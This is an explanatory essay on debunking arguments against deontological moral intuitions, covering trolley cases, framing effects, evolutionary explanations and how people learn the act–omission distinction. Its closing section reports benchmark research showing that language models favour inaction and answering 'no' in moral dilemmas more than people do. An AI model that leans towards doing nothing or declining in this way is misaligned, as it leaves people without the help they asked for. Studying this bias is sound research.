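Personal force can also explain only part of the gap between cases. In Greene's figures, approval is 32 percentage points higher for a trap door with a distant switch than for the push, and another 18 points higher for the loop. Even a completely successful argument about force would show only that people should treat the push and the trap door alike, not that they should treat either like the loop.

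Many philosophers support the doctrine of double effect by comparing the switch and footbridge cases. Kumar and May observe that if people judge these cases differently for morally irrelevant reasons, the comparison no longer supports the doctrine. But the smaller difference that Hauser and colleagues found between their two loop cases cannot come from personal force, so the doctrine would keep some of its intuitive support.

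Most deontological judgements have nothing to do with pushing people. Deontologists also condemn lying, coercion and breaking promises, even when these would do some good. Kumar and May mention the judgement that slavery violates people's autonomy and self-respect whatever its effects on overall welfare. An argument about muscular force does not affect any of these judgements. *Problems for Moral Debunkers* (Königs 2022) distinguishes this "scope problem" from the "backfiring problem", in which an argument against deontology also undermines the judgements that a consequentialist wants to keep.

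Deontologists can also turn the argument against consequentialism. Berker suggests they could object that consequentialist intuitions fail to reflect something relevant, such as the fact that the five and the one are separate people, so that a benefit to the five does not compensate the one. Liao (2017) argues that if we accept Greene's method, brain-imaging results may call the reliability of consequentialist judgements into question too. Neither point vindicates deontology, but a debunker who wants to favour consequentialism has to answer the charge that consequentialists overlook the separateness of persons, which is one of the oldest disputes between the two theories.

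### General principles and particular cases

The argument uses a general intuition, that personal force doesn't matter morally, to overrule an intuition about a particular case. Königs asks what this assumes about the two kinds of intuition. Intuitions about cases might outrank general ones, the two might have equal standing, or general intuitions might outrank those about cases.

If intuitions about cases take priority over general intuitions, the argument fails, because a person who is sure that the push is worse than the trap door should conclude that personal force matters. If general intuitions take priority, the argument works but achieves little. A deontologist who accepts this ranking will not base a moral theory on reactions to trolley cases, and can appeal instead to general claims, such as that people have rights or that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss. These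 claims seem plausible in their own right, and evidence about personal force does not undermine them. The argument is therefore most useful if the two kinds of intuition carry equal weight, and even then Königs thinks it would help without settling the debate.

Singer, Unger and Kagan all distrust intuitions about cases and prefer general ones, so on this view they had little need of the experiments. Kamm is the philosopher critics usually accuse of trusting cases too much, but even she writes that a principle must do more than fit judgements about cases. It must also express a plausible value or a plausible idea of how people are related to each other. Königs thinks she shows little interest in testing her principles this way in practice.

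His objection is strongest when applied to philosophers who have thought about their principles and can defend them independently. Most people have no moral theory to rely on, so they may learn something important from finding out what influences their verdicts. Such findings may also matter for principles that depend heavily on cases. The doctrine of double effect is probably one, since few people would find it obvious without examples. Philosophers' support for it also shifted with the order of the trolley cases, so that support may depend on their reactions to those cases.

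### Influences and reasons

In *The Normative Significance of Cognitive Science Reconsidered* (2020), Dustin Locke rejects the argument's assumption that any influence by an irrelevant factor is a defect. He argues that Greene has shown, at best, that some deontological judgements are sensitive to factors we consider irrelevant, and that sensitivity alone does not undermine a judgement. On his view, research would undermine a judgement if it showed that people treat such a factor as a reason for it.

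A factor can influence a judgment without being the reason for it. For example, a radiologist looking at an X-ray in good light notices a thin fracture that she would miss in a dim room. The lighting influences her diagnosis but has nothing to do with whether the bone is broken. Her reason for the diagnosis is the line on the X-ray, so learning about the lighting's influence gives her no reason to withdraw it. She would be making a mistake, however, if she took the patient's surname as evidence of a fracture.

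Imagining the personal force of a push may help people notice that the man has a claim not to be used, which applies equally in the trap door case but may be easier to overlook there. Personal force would then influence the verdict, but the man's claim would be the reason for it. Imagining a push may also upset people so much that they stop thinking about the five. Approval rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

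Demaree-Cotton, in *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, questions the same step. A factor has counterfactual influence on a judgement if changing the factor would have changed the judgement. She argues that this influence is not enough to show that the judgement comes from a defective process, because that depends on the mechanism by which the factor influences the judgement. The radiologist's two diagnoses depend on the light in the same way, but only the one she makes in the dim room is faulty.

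Kumar and Campbell's version of the argument survives this objection better than the original does. The radiologist cannot reasonably believe both that the bone is broken and that it isn't. Likewise, people who accept that personal force makes no moral difference cannot reasonably judge the push and the trap door differently if the cases differ in no other way. To decide which verdict to give up, they still need to understand how personal force influenced them.

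This also weakens Berker's claim that the psychological process stops mattering once we know which features a judgement responds to. If it matters whether a feature draws attention to a good reason or replaces one, then it matters how the mind gets from the feature to the verdict. There is still little evidence about how it does. Some people are reluctant to defend physical contact as a moral reason, which suggests that they did not consciously treat it as one, though they might have done so without realising it.

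### Order and wording

The second premise is easiest to grant for the effects of order and wording, known as framing effects. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used them in *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008) to challenge a much wider group of judgements. His target was moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without any support from other beliefs. His argument is roughly this:

1. Order and wording influence moral intuitions.
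2. Neither has any bearing on whether an intuition is true.
3. So a person who knows this should not trust an intuition without some further evidence that it is reliable.

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks people can sometimes get the further evidence, so his conclusion doesn't imply that nobody has moral knowledge. Kumar and May suspect that his conclusion is hard to accept without doubting moral knowledge more broadly, because checking whether an intuition is accurate requires some idea of what accuracy would be in ethics, and that idea probably relies on other intuitions. The argument doesn't favour consequentialism, since framing can affect approval as easily as condemnation.

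Kumar and May's main reply is that framing effects are too small to undermine most moral beliefs. They cite Demaree-Cotton (2016), who found that roughly 80% of intuitions subject to framing effects did not change, even excluding studies that found no effect. They add that average ratings usually stay on the same side of the scale, and that those that cross the midpoint do so only slightly, as if participants had no firm view to begin with. They know of no experiment in which order or wording affects whether people condemn someone for deliberately poisoning an innocent colleague.

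Kumar and May see this as one side of a general dilemma for debunkers. Framing is clearly irrelevant, but its influence is weak. Broader influences such as emotion or evolution may affect many moral beliefs, but it is much less clear that they always mislead. *Intuitions, Experiments, and Armchairs*, a 2014 chapter by Nikil Mukerji, also rejects the claim that framing effects and debunking explanations give us reason to ignore intuitions about cases altogether. To see how much a framing effect can reveal about reliability, suppose that 100 people judge the switch case, and that ten of them would answer differently depending on whether they read it before or after the footbridge case.

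| Number of people | Switch case first | Footbridge case first |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | approve | approve |
| 20 | condemn | condemn |
| 10 | approve | condemn |

If the question has one correct answer regardless of order, each of the ten people is wrong in exactly one of the two orders. That makes 10 wrong answers out of 200, so order effects alone imply an average error rate of at least 5%.

A stable answer may still be wrong, so accuracy could be far below 95%. If approval is correct, 20 people are wrong when the switch case comes first and 30 when it comes second, so average accuracy is 75%. If condemnation is correct, 80 and then 70 people are wrong, and average accuracy is 25%. We cannot determine from the framing effect which figure is right. In this example, the disagreement between the 70 people who always approve and the 20 who always condemn is much stronger evidence of error than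 the ten changed answers.

It also doesn't follow that each person should abandon their answer. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a verdict, and that this confidence would be justified if the order had no effect. She then learns that one answer in ten depends on the order, but has no idea whether hers does. If it does, it is as likely to be wrong as right. Her confidence should therefore fall to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, or 86%. If two answers in ten depended on the order, it should fall to 82%. These reductions are real, but she still has good reason to believe the verdict.

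The calculation treats all judgements as equally vulnerable, which they are not. Someone torn about the switch case should probably lower her confidence by more than the calculation implies, and someone condemning a poisoner by less. But a settled view may offer little protection, since it did not help the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments. A judgement unaffected by the order of the cases may still change with their wording, so the share of answers that depend on some irrelevant detail could be larger than any one experiment suggests.

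Reassuring figures may also understate how unstable people's answers are. In most experiments, each participant sees the cases in only one order, so researchers can measure the difference between two groups but not how many people would change their minds. A fall in approval from 80 to 70 out of 100 could mean that ten people switched to condemnation. It could also mean that 25 switched to condemnation and 15 to approval, which would make 40 unstable answers and an error rate of at least 20%. Testing the same people in both orders would help settle this, but they might remember and repeat their first answers.

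## Arguments from where the intuitions come from

A debunker can attack the process that produced a belief without identifying the feature of a case that people respond to. Someone who learns that a belief came from wishful thinking has reason to doubt it, whatever details prompted the wish. Kumar and May likewise treat evolutionary debunking arguments as attacks on a defective process. But one process usually produces many beliefs, so an argument against it may undermine more of them than the debunker wants.

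### Close-up violence

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, gives an evolutionary explanation of why people judge the switch and footbridge cases differently:

1. For most of our evolutionary history, our ancestors lived in small groups and could harm each other only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing, strangling or clubbing.
2. They therefore evolved immediate emotional responses to this kind of violence.
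3. The thought of pushing the man triggers such a response. The thought of throwing a switch does not, because it resembles nothing our ancestors did.
4. It makes no moral difference how long a method of killing has existed.
5. So there is no point in looking for a principle that justifies judging the two cases differently.

Many philosophers follow John Rawls in seeking a "reflective equilibrium", adjusting a theory and their considered judgements until the two fit. Singer sees little point in fitting a theory to judgements that come from evolved responses. He admits that his paper only sketches an argument.

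The first two steps are speculative. Newnham (2019), in *A Critique of Evolutionary Debunking Arguments in Moral Philosophy*, points out that nobody can test whether a tendency towards certain moral beliefs affected how many children early humans had. Hauskeller (2015) thinks the explanation predicts the wrong response. If small groups often fought over scarce resources, evolution should have left people fairly unconcerned about killing strangers, including the man on the footbridge.

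Singer could answer that most of the people our ancestors could have pushed belonged to their own group. Killing one of them could lose them an ally or provoke revenge, so a general aversion to pushing might have helped ancestors survive and reproduce even if it sometimes protected an outsider. This is possible, but such an answer is easy to invent after seeing which response needs explaining.

A rival explanation, based on Cushman's theory of learned value, is that the aversion comes from childhood experience of pushing and its results. If so, the aversion is at least loosely connected to the morally relevant fact that pushing hurts people.

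Even if Singer's explanation is correct, it doesn't apply to the distinction between killing and letting die. A million years ago, people could leave a companion to starve or drown as easily as they could strangle him. A debunker therefore needs a different explanation of why people judge omissions more leniently than acts.

The fourth step is hard to deny, but a very old response can still be reliable, as fear of heights is. To discredit the response to the push, Singer must show that it came from a process that had nothing to do with right and wrong. That argument is hard to limit to one intuition.

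### Whether the argument spreads

Koon (2021) contrasts the moral sense with eyesight. Natural selection favoured eyes that produce true beliefs because an animal that sees its surroundings accurately is better at finding food and avoiding predators. According to the usual scientific account, natural selection favoured the moral sense because it helped people gain from cooperation, and moral beliefs could do that whether or not they were true.

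Sharon Street made the best-known general argument of this kind in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against realism, the view that some things are valuable or right independently of what anyone thinks or feels. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, such as their own survival and their children's welfare. Street asks how this influence relates to the independent truths that realists believe in.

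Realists might say that evolution's influence on our moral judgments has no relation to moral truths. It would then be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had led people to the truth. Street compares this to letting the wind and tides steer a boat and hoping to arrive in Bermuda. Realists might instead say that our ancestors had more descendants because they grasped moral truths. Street thinks this is a worse scientific explanation than the simpler one that parents who value their children look after them, which makes the children more likely to survive. This would be so even if there were no moral truths.

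One reply is that people can reflect on their evolved attitudes and correct them, and Newnham defends a version of it. Street answers that people have to assess some values by relying on others, which evolution has also influenced.

Street rejects realism rather than concluding that people should give up their moral beliefs, because there is no coincidence to explain if moral truth depends on people's attitudes. Realists face the same dilemma whether they condemn the push or approve of it, so her argument gives no advantage to consequentialism.

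Guy Kahane argued in 2011 that a selective version of the argument cannot work. Kumar and May quote him as saying that a legitimate piecemeal use of such arguments "seems utterly implausible". Utilitarians believe that suffering is bad and that people have reason to prevent it. Evolution can explain these beliefs at least as easily as it explains an aversion to pushing, since animals that did not mind pain would not live long. If an evolutionary origin discredits the judgement about the push, it seems to discredit the utilitarian's reason for saving the five too.

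Singer anticipated part of this objection. He argued that the judgement that five deaths are a greater tragedy than one does not seem to come from our evolutionary past. Evolution can explain why people care about relatives, those who return favours and perhaps their own group. It cannot easily explain concern for all human beings as such, because selection between species is too slow and rare to have much effect. Singer therefore called the judgement about the five deaths a "rational intuition" and compared it to Henry Sidgwick's axiom that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe.

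Singer also relied on an interpretation of response times that Greene has since given up, but the claim about the origin of impartial concern does not depend on it.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer developed this claim in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012). They proposed three conditions for trusting an intuition. The intuition should seem self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers should agree with it independently, and it should not be plausibly explained as the product of evolution or another process that does not track truth. They argued that the axiom of impartial benevolence meets all three conditions, while egoism and special concern for one's family fail the third.

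They also had to explain how evolved creatures could know such an axiom. They answered that our ancestors benefited from a general ability to reason, and that this ability also lets people discover things that never helped anyone survive, such as advanced mathematics.

The axiom may instead have developed from an evolved attitude, partly through reasoning. Members of a group that depends on cooperation could benefit from rules that treat them alike, and later generations could apply the same rules to outsiders.

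Kahane's main reply, in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014), applies even if the axiom escapes debunking. The axiom compares the good of different people without specifying what is good for them, so utilitarians also need the belief that suffering is bad. That belief has an obvious evolutionary explanation, and if such an explanation discredits a belief, they lose it. They might argue that anyone in pain can tell directly that pain is bad. But then they accept that a belief can be trustworthy despite its evolutionary origin, and parents can similarly defend their conviction that they have special reasons to care for their own children.

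The axiom also does not settle the footbridge case. A deontologist can agree that the large man's good matters as much as that of each person on the track, and still hold that nobody may kill him to save them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would need to argue separately that people should always bring about the greatest total good. The evolutionary argument would help them only if it undermined every reason to think otherwise, including the general claims about rights that many deontologists accept without relying on trolley cases.

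### Unfamiliar problems

With his indirect route, Greene tries to avoid this difficulty by accepting that evolved responses are often reliable. In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, he compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings work well in the conditions the manufacturer designed them for, while manual mode is slower but more flexible. People's automatic moral responses likewise owe their quality to trial and error, through natural selection, cultural development or personal experience.

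Greene calls a problem unfamiliar if people have inadequate experience of all three kinds. He thinks it would be a "cognitive miracle" if automatic responses handled such problems well, as it would be if someone who had never seen a car could drive one by instinct. He therefore advises relying less on automatic responses to them and more on conscious reasoning. He treats persistent moral disagreement as one sign that a problem is unfamiliar.

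Butterfill, in teaching notes on moral psychology, supports a similar conclusion by comparing moral intuitions with intuitions about physical objects. The physical intuitions are reliable enough to provide knowledge, but only in situations that were common and important throughout human evolution. People are good at catching a ball, but many wrongly expect a parcel dropped from a plane to fall straight down. Moral intuitions may likewise be reliable about sharing food in a small band, but Butterfill thinks they are unlikely to be reliable about trolley cases, because decisions to harm one person to save others have probably been rare.

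This argument requires only the premise that a response shaped by one kind of situation may fail in another, not the stronger premise that natural selection never tracks moral truth. It is hard to decide, however, which situations are of the same kind.

Singer and Greene both want to discredit the reaction to the push, but their arguments are hard to combine. Singer explains the reaction by saying that a situation like the footbridge case was likely to arise while humans were evolving, whereas the switch case is new. If automatic responses are more reliable in familiar situations, people then have more reason to trust their reaction to the push. Greene needs to describe the footbridge case as pushing one person to save five others, which is unfamiliar even if pushing someone to his death is not. Both descriptions are accurate, and the argument doesn't establish which of them matters for reliability.

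The scope and backfiring problems that Königs raises for debunkers in general also arise here. Lying, betrayal and broken promises have been part of human life for as long as people have had language, so the argument does not apply to deontological judgements about them. The argument can also backfire, because the judgement that five deaths outweigh one killing in the footbridge case concerns the same unfamiliar problem as the judgement that the push is wrong. Consciously working out the totals does not show that totals are what matter. Someone in manual mode could just as well reason carefully from the premise that people have rights to the conclusion that the push is wrong.

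Greene answers that nearly everyone already cares about happiness and suffering, so these can serve as a common currency when the automatic responses of different groups conflict. This is a good practical reason to settle disputes with consequentialism, but it does not show that the push is right, because a compromise can be useful without being correct.

Conscious reasoning also needs experience. In *Moral Tribes*, Greene treats conscious reasoning as a general tool, and one series of experiments partly supports him. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, participants faced up to 13 dilemmas and learned from the results of their choices. Weighing costs and benefits led to better outcomes in one condition, and following moral rules did in the other. At first, about half of the participants chose each option. They then changed their approach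 more systematically when weighing costs and benefits was successful. One suggested explanation is that people can apply cost–benefit reasoning anywhere as a single strategy, whereas different dilemmas involve different moral rules.

These results suggest that people can transfer cost-benefit reasoning to new problems more easily than they can transfer rules, and that their trust in cost-benefit reasoning depends on seeing its outcomes. Someone facing a completely new problem has no such feedback about either method. The experiments cannot show which method is morally better, because the feedback counted better outcomes as success.

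### Deontology as rationalisation

Even if intuitions about cases are unreliable, a deontologist may have good arguments for the same conclusions. Greene tries to rebut this defence in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*. He thinks deontological philosophers mostly have strong feelings that certain acts are wrong and then build theories to make sense of those feelings.

Part of the evidence comes from Jonathan Haidt's research on the story of the brother and sister who have sex once. Singer reports that most people quickly condemned the pair and then looked for reasons. Some mentioned inbreeding or harm to the siblings, although the story rules out both. Many eventually said they could not explain their view but just knew it was wrong. They kept the verdict after withdrawing their reasons, so those reasons probably did not produce it.

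Greene extends this to philosophy with the example of a woman who praises some of the men she dates for their wit or kindness and finds fault with the rest. A friend notices that she likes nearly all the tall men and hardly any of the shorter ones. The friend can reasonably suspect that she is attracted to height, even though each of her explanations sounds plausible.

Greene's main philosophical example is punishment. Many deontologists think wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if punishing them does no further good. Evolution may have given people a desire for retribution because retribution discourages others from harming them. Greene argues that it would be a surprising coincidence if philosophers had independently discovered a moral truth that matched this desire so well. He thinks they are more likely to be rationalising the desire.

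This is a reason for suspicion, and so is the study in which philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect varied with the order of the trolley cases. If the principle were guiding their verdicts, the order should not have changed whether they accepted it. But deontological theories do not always match common feelings. Kant held that lying is wrong even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding, which most people find hard to believe. A philosopher who only wanted to justify ordinary reactions would have had no reason to say this.

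The charge also does not show that the arguments are bad. Mathematicians often feel sure of a theorem long before they can prove it, and this does not make the proof weaker. Someone without time to check an argument might reasonably discount it on learning that its author had a motive to believe the conclusion. But a reader who can examine the premises should do so, since the author's motives do not affect whether they are true. Consequentialists may also have motives, such as a liking for simple theories or a weak aversion to harming people.

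### What leniency towards omissions might be for

The evolutionary argument about close-up violence does not explain why people judge acts and omissions differently. Some researchers attribute the difference to what people stand to gain or lose by condemning others.

In *The omission effect in moral cognition* (2011), Peter DeScioli, Rebecca Bruening and Robert Kurzban proposed that people judge omissions leniently because omissions leave less evidence, and an accuser whom nobody supports may make an enemy or lose friends. If one man pushes another into a river, witnesses can say what they saw, but a bystander who fails to throw a rope can claim that he froze or did not notice the danger.

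This account predicts that leniency disappears when there is clear evidence that someone chose not to help. DeScioli and colleagues tested this with stories in which a person who could have saved a victim's life instead pressed a button. The button had no effect on the victim, but pressing it showed that the person had decided against a rescue. Participants judged this person as harshly as someone who directly caused a death.

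In a second paper from 2011, *The omission strategy*, DeScioli, John Christner and Kurzban asked whether people take advantage of this leniency. They used a game in which one player could take money from another either by acting or by doing nothing. Players chose omission more often when a third person could punish them. This would be expected if people choose omissions partly to avoid condemnation, but it is harder to explain if they simply find acting more unpleasant.

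In *Game Theory and Morality* (2016), Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Carlos David Navarrete treat punishment as a coordination problem, in which witnesses want to punish a wrongdoer only if others will join in. Each witness must therefore consider what the others believe, and what the others think everyone else believes.

Suppose that joining others in punishing someone is worth 1 to a witness, punishing alone is worth −2, and staying out of it is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the others will join in, punishing is worth *p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, or 3*p* − 2. The witness therefore gains by punishing only if *p* is greater than two thirds.

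If everyone sees a push, and sees that the others have seen it too, *p* may be close to 1. It can be lower for an omission. A witness might be 90% sure that a man deliberately let someone drown, yet think there is only an even chance that the others will punish him, because from where they stood he may have seemed to be in shock. With *p* at 0.5, punishing is worth −0.5 on average, so her doubt about the others keeps her from punishing him, even though she has little doubt about what he did.

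The two accounts are closely related but can make different predictions. If evidence alone matters, a single witness with proof that an omission was deliberate should judge it as harshly as an act. If coordination matters, leniency toward omissions should disappear only when the proof is public. It should also be weaker where nobody needs allies, such as when a parent punishes a child or a person decides whether to stay friends with someone. The button experiment cannot distinguish the accounts, because pressing a button provides evidence that others could also see.

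Some results don't fit either account well. In the medical experiment by Spranca and colleagues, participants preferred doing nothing even when they imagined being the patient, although nobody would punish a patient for choosing treatment. People also often judge deliberate omissions leniently in stories that explicitly state the agent's intention. Defenders can answer that people follow a habit that works well enough in most real situations, instead of calculating the chance of support each time. This answer is plausible, but it makes the accounts harder to refute.

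If either account is correct, it undermines one belief about omissions and supports another. People's reactions would give less support to the claim that letting die is less bad in itself than killing, because how easily witnesses can prove or punish something does not seem to affect how wrong it is. A person who lets a child drown does not behave better because nobody is there to see it.

But they would also give the contrast a purpose as a rule about blame and punishment. Communities that punished every suspected omission would punish many people who had only been slow or confused. Consequentialists can accept this reason for treating omissions more leniently. Similarly, Singer thinks people should push the man in the footbridge case, but that we may not want to praise those who are capable of it, because they might also push people when it would not save lives.

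### Learning a rule from a few examples

A third explanation is that people learn the difference between acts and omissions from how others teach them rules. Nichols, in *Rational rules*, calls a rule act-based if it prohibits people from causing certain consequences but not from allowing them to occur or persist, and consequence-based if it prohibits both. Parents rarely say which kind they mean and usually just tell a child not to do something.

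May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains the idea with dice. A friend has dice with between six and ten sides, picks one and rolls it twelve times without telling you which it is. Every roll is below six. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but they are about 460 times more likely with the six-sided die than with the ten-sided one. The general rule, called the "size principle", is that when several hypotheses fit the evidence, the one that allows the fewest possibilities gains the most support, other things being equal.

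An act-based rule covers fewer possibilities than a consequence-based one, because the harms a person causes are only some of the harms they could prevent. Suppose a new pupil is working out a classroom rule about paint on the tables. The rule might cover ten kinds of incident. In four, a child spills the paint, and in the other six, a child leaves paint that someone else spilt. The act-based rule forbids the first four, and the consequence-based rule forbids all ten.

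The pupil starts with no preference between the two rules and assumes that the teacher's corrections are a random sample of the incidents that break the rule. Every correction so far has been for spilling paint. This was certain if the rule is act-based, but if it is consequence-based, each correction had a four in ten chance of being for a spill. Each correction therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the act-based rule by 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5.

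| Corrections, all for spilling paint | Odds for the act-based rule | Probability that the rule is act-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 6.25 to 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 15.6 to 1 | 94% |
| 4 | 39.1 to 1 | 98% |

The teacher has never said that pupils may leave other people's spills alone, but after four corrections the pupil can be almost sure of it. If the teacher then scolds someone for ignoring a spill, the pupil should drop the act-based rule at once, because it is inconsistent with the scolding.

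In experiments, people reach this conclusion even faster. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) found that participants inferred an act-based rule from a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that this tendency is not innate and that people have learned from earlier rules what to expect of a new one. They call this general expectation an "overhypothesis".

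If most of the rules a pupil knows are act-based, she might start 80% confident that the new one is too. A single correction for spilling would raise her confidence to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4), or 91%. A pupil from a school where most rules are consequence-based might start at 20%, and the same correction would raise her confidence to only 38%. She should still think she probably has to wipe up other people's paint.

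Ayars and Nichols found this kind of difference in three studies. In the first, participants learned three rules, either all act-based or all consequence-based, and then saw a new one. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think the new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome. In the second, three consequence-based rules had more effect than one. In the third, participants who read about laws that punish people even for accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents. These results show that experience can change people's expectations about rules, but not that the original expectation came entirely from experience, since people might also be able to unlearn an innate tendency.

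People do not follow the size principle perfectly. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested a related question, whether people think a rule applies to everyone or only to one group. Participants saw four members of one group on an island break a rule about clothing. When that group made up a fifth of the islanders, 54% of the interpretable responses applied the rule to that group alone, compared with 43% when it made up four fifths. The size principle predicts a difference in this direction, but someone who started from even odds and applied it strictly would have been nearly certain in the first case that the rule applied only to that group. Children aged seven and eight also responded to the size of the group. Those aged five and six mostly applied the rule to everyone, which makes it less certain that young children learn about acts and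 omissions in this way.

If people do learn the asymmetry this way, that does not make them irrational. The pupil drew the conclusion that best fitted her evidence, and no emotional reaction or irrelevant detail misled her. May notes that the same reasoning could lead people to think that a rule covers intended harm but not side effects. It can also lead them to wider rules where the evidence supports them. For example, people blame each other for unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays, which are all failures to act. May adds that AI systems might provide evidence against the theory if they failed to learn moral rules under the conditions children are in.

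However, the pupil has evidence about which rule the teacher enforces, not about whether the rule is good. Partington and colleagues mention an anthropologist's report that the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. A child could learn this rule without any mistake in reasoning, and the rule would still be unfair to the villagers. The learning theory rebuts the claim that the asymmetry comes from a defective way of thinking, but it doesn't show whether the asymmetry is correct.

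The calculation also assumes that the teacher would correct both kinds of offence if both were against the rule. If omissions are harder to notice, a lack of corrections for them is weaker evidence that the rule permits them. Suppose the teacher notices every spill but only half the times a pupil ignores one. Under a consequence-based rule, the chance that a correction is for a spill then rises from 4 in 10 to 4 in 7. Three such corrections would make the pupil only 84% sure that the rule is act-based, not 94%. If the teacher never notices omissions, the corrections are not evidence for either rule over the other. A pupil who overlooks this will think that the rule permits omissions when they are only hard to notice.

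The theory also does not explain why so many rules are act-based. May reports Nichols's suggestion that such rules serve people's aims better, partly because they are easier to follow and enforce. The accounts based on evidence and coordination propose something similar, so the theories may be compatible. Communities might adopt act-based rules because the rules are practical, and children might then reasonably infer them from the examples they see. None of this explains why people object more to pushing someone than to dropping them through a trap door, since both are acts.

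### Rini's regress

A debunker has to claim that some process does not track moral truth. In *Debunking debunking* (2016), Regina Rini argues that we cannot claim this "without making some moral judgments ourselves" (quoted in Butterfill). Singer, for example, judges that how old a method of killing is makes no moral difference. That judgement has a psychological cause too. To rely on it, he must decide whether its cause tracks moral truth, which requires another moral judgement with its own cause. Rini concludes that nearly any attempt to debunk a particular moral judgement in this way risks starting a regress.

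The regress is a serious threat only if people must prove a judgement reliable before using it. Few people accept that requirement in other areas. Someone can use one ruler to show that another is too short without checking the first against a third. The requirement would also prevent Singer's opponents from relying on their condemnation of the push. A debunker can reasonably start from a judgement that both sides accept, and need not defend it until someone gives a specific reason to doubt it.

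That defence works well for the claim that muscular force is morally irrelevant, because most deontologists accept that claim. It works less well for broad evolutionary arguments. If evolution is a reason to distrust moral judgements in general, it is also a specific reason to doubt whichever judgement the debunker starts from.

Butterfill thinks a loose version of the argument from unfamiliar problems avoids the regress, because it does not depend on any moral evaluation of psychological causes. Its only premise is that fast processes are unreliable in situations unlike those that shaped them. But reliability means getting the right answers, and it is harder to say which answers are right in ethics than in driving. A driver who relies on untrained instinct will soon hit something, and everyone will agree that this is a failure. To say that experience has made a moral response more reliable,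 a debunker needs to know what counts as a moral failure. If the debunker counts it as a failure when people die who could have lived, a deontologist will object that this depends on how they could have been saved.

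## Acts and omissions in language models

A language model that usually recommends doing nothing may tend to avoid action, or it may favour the outcomes that doing nothing produces in the researcher's stories. Researchers separate these explanations with paired frames, two versions of one dilemma with the same two possible outcomes. Doing nothing leads to one outcome in the first version and to the other in the second.

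### Paired frames

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) from 218 such pairs. In one, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the action frame, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the model must say whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the omission frame, the friend will kill the deer unless stopped, and the model must say whether to stop the friend. "No" means doing nothing in both frames, but the deer goes on suffering in the first and dies quickly in the second.

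| Action frame: have the friend kill it? | Omission frame: stop the friend? | What happens to the deer | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Suffers in the first, dies quickly in the second | Inaction in both |
| Yes | Yes | Dies quickly in the first, suffers in the second | Action in both |
| Yes | No | Dies quickly in both | Consistent outcome |
| No | Yes | Suffers in both | Consistent outcome |

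Lee and colleagues calculate three rates from these responses. The omission bias rate is the share of pairs in which the model chooses inaction in both frames, the action bias rate is the share in which it chooses action in both, and the frame-consistent rate is the share in which it chooses the same outcome in both. Every pair falls into exactly one of these groups. Across 218 scenarios, Gemma-3-12B, a small model from Google, chose inaction twice in 120 (a rate of 0.550), action twice in 2 (0.009), and the same outcome twice in 96 (0.440).

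An omission bias rate above zero does not by itself show a leaning towards inaction. A model that answered at random would choose inaction in both frames a quarter of the time, and action in both another quarter. The better sign of a leaning is the difference between these two rates. A consistent pair always contains one action and one inaction, so the share of all answers that favour doing nothing is

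0.5 + (omission bias rate − action bias rate) ÷ 2.

For Gemma-3-12B this comes to 0.77, well above the 0.5 of a model with no leaning either way.

### When "no" always means doing nothing

A yes-no bias, which is a tendency to give one of the two answers however the question is worded, can look like omission bias. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, "no" means inaction in every question, so a program that always printed "no" without processing the story would get an omission bias rate of 1.

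Researchers can separate the two biases by asking about each situation twice, once so that "no" means doing nothing and once so that "yes" means doing nothing. The second question might be "Will you leave the deer as it is?" in the action frame and "Will you let your friend go ahead?" in the omission frame.

Suppose a model chooses inaction 80% of the time when "no" means inaction and 60% of the time when "yes" means inaction. Across the two wordings, it chooses inaction 70% of the time on average, 20 points above an even split. It answers "no" 80% of the time with the first wording and 40% with the second, an average of 60%, which is 10 points above an even split. A researcher who used only the first wording would attribute all 30 points above an even split to omission bias, although 10 of them come from the model's tendency to answer "no".

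If the model instead chose inaction 80% of the time with the first wording and 20% with the second, it would have no omission bias. A test that used only the first wording could not distinguish these two models.

### Models compared with people

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models' answers with people's and measures both biases. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The researchers asked the models either to advise someone facing a dilemma or to answer as a person would.

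Study 1 used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen of the dilemmas were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide, in which one option broke a moral rule for a better result. The other nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought, in which a person's own interests conflicted with the good of a group.

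In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than people did. Dolan reports that the models favoured inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so respect for rules can explain only part of the pattern.

According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people answering questions about helping others chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when it meant doing nothing, such as staying in a job that the person hates but that helps many others.

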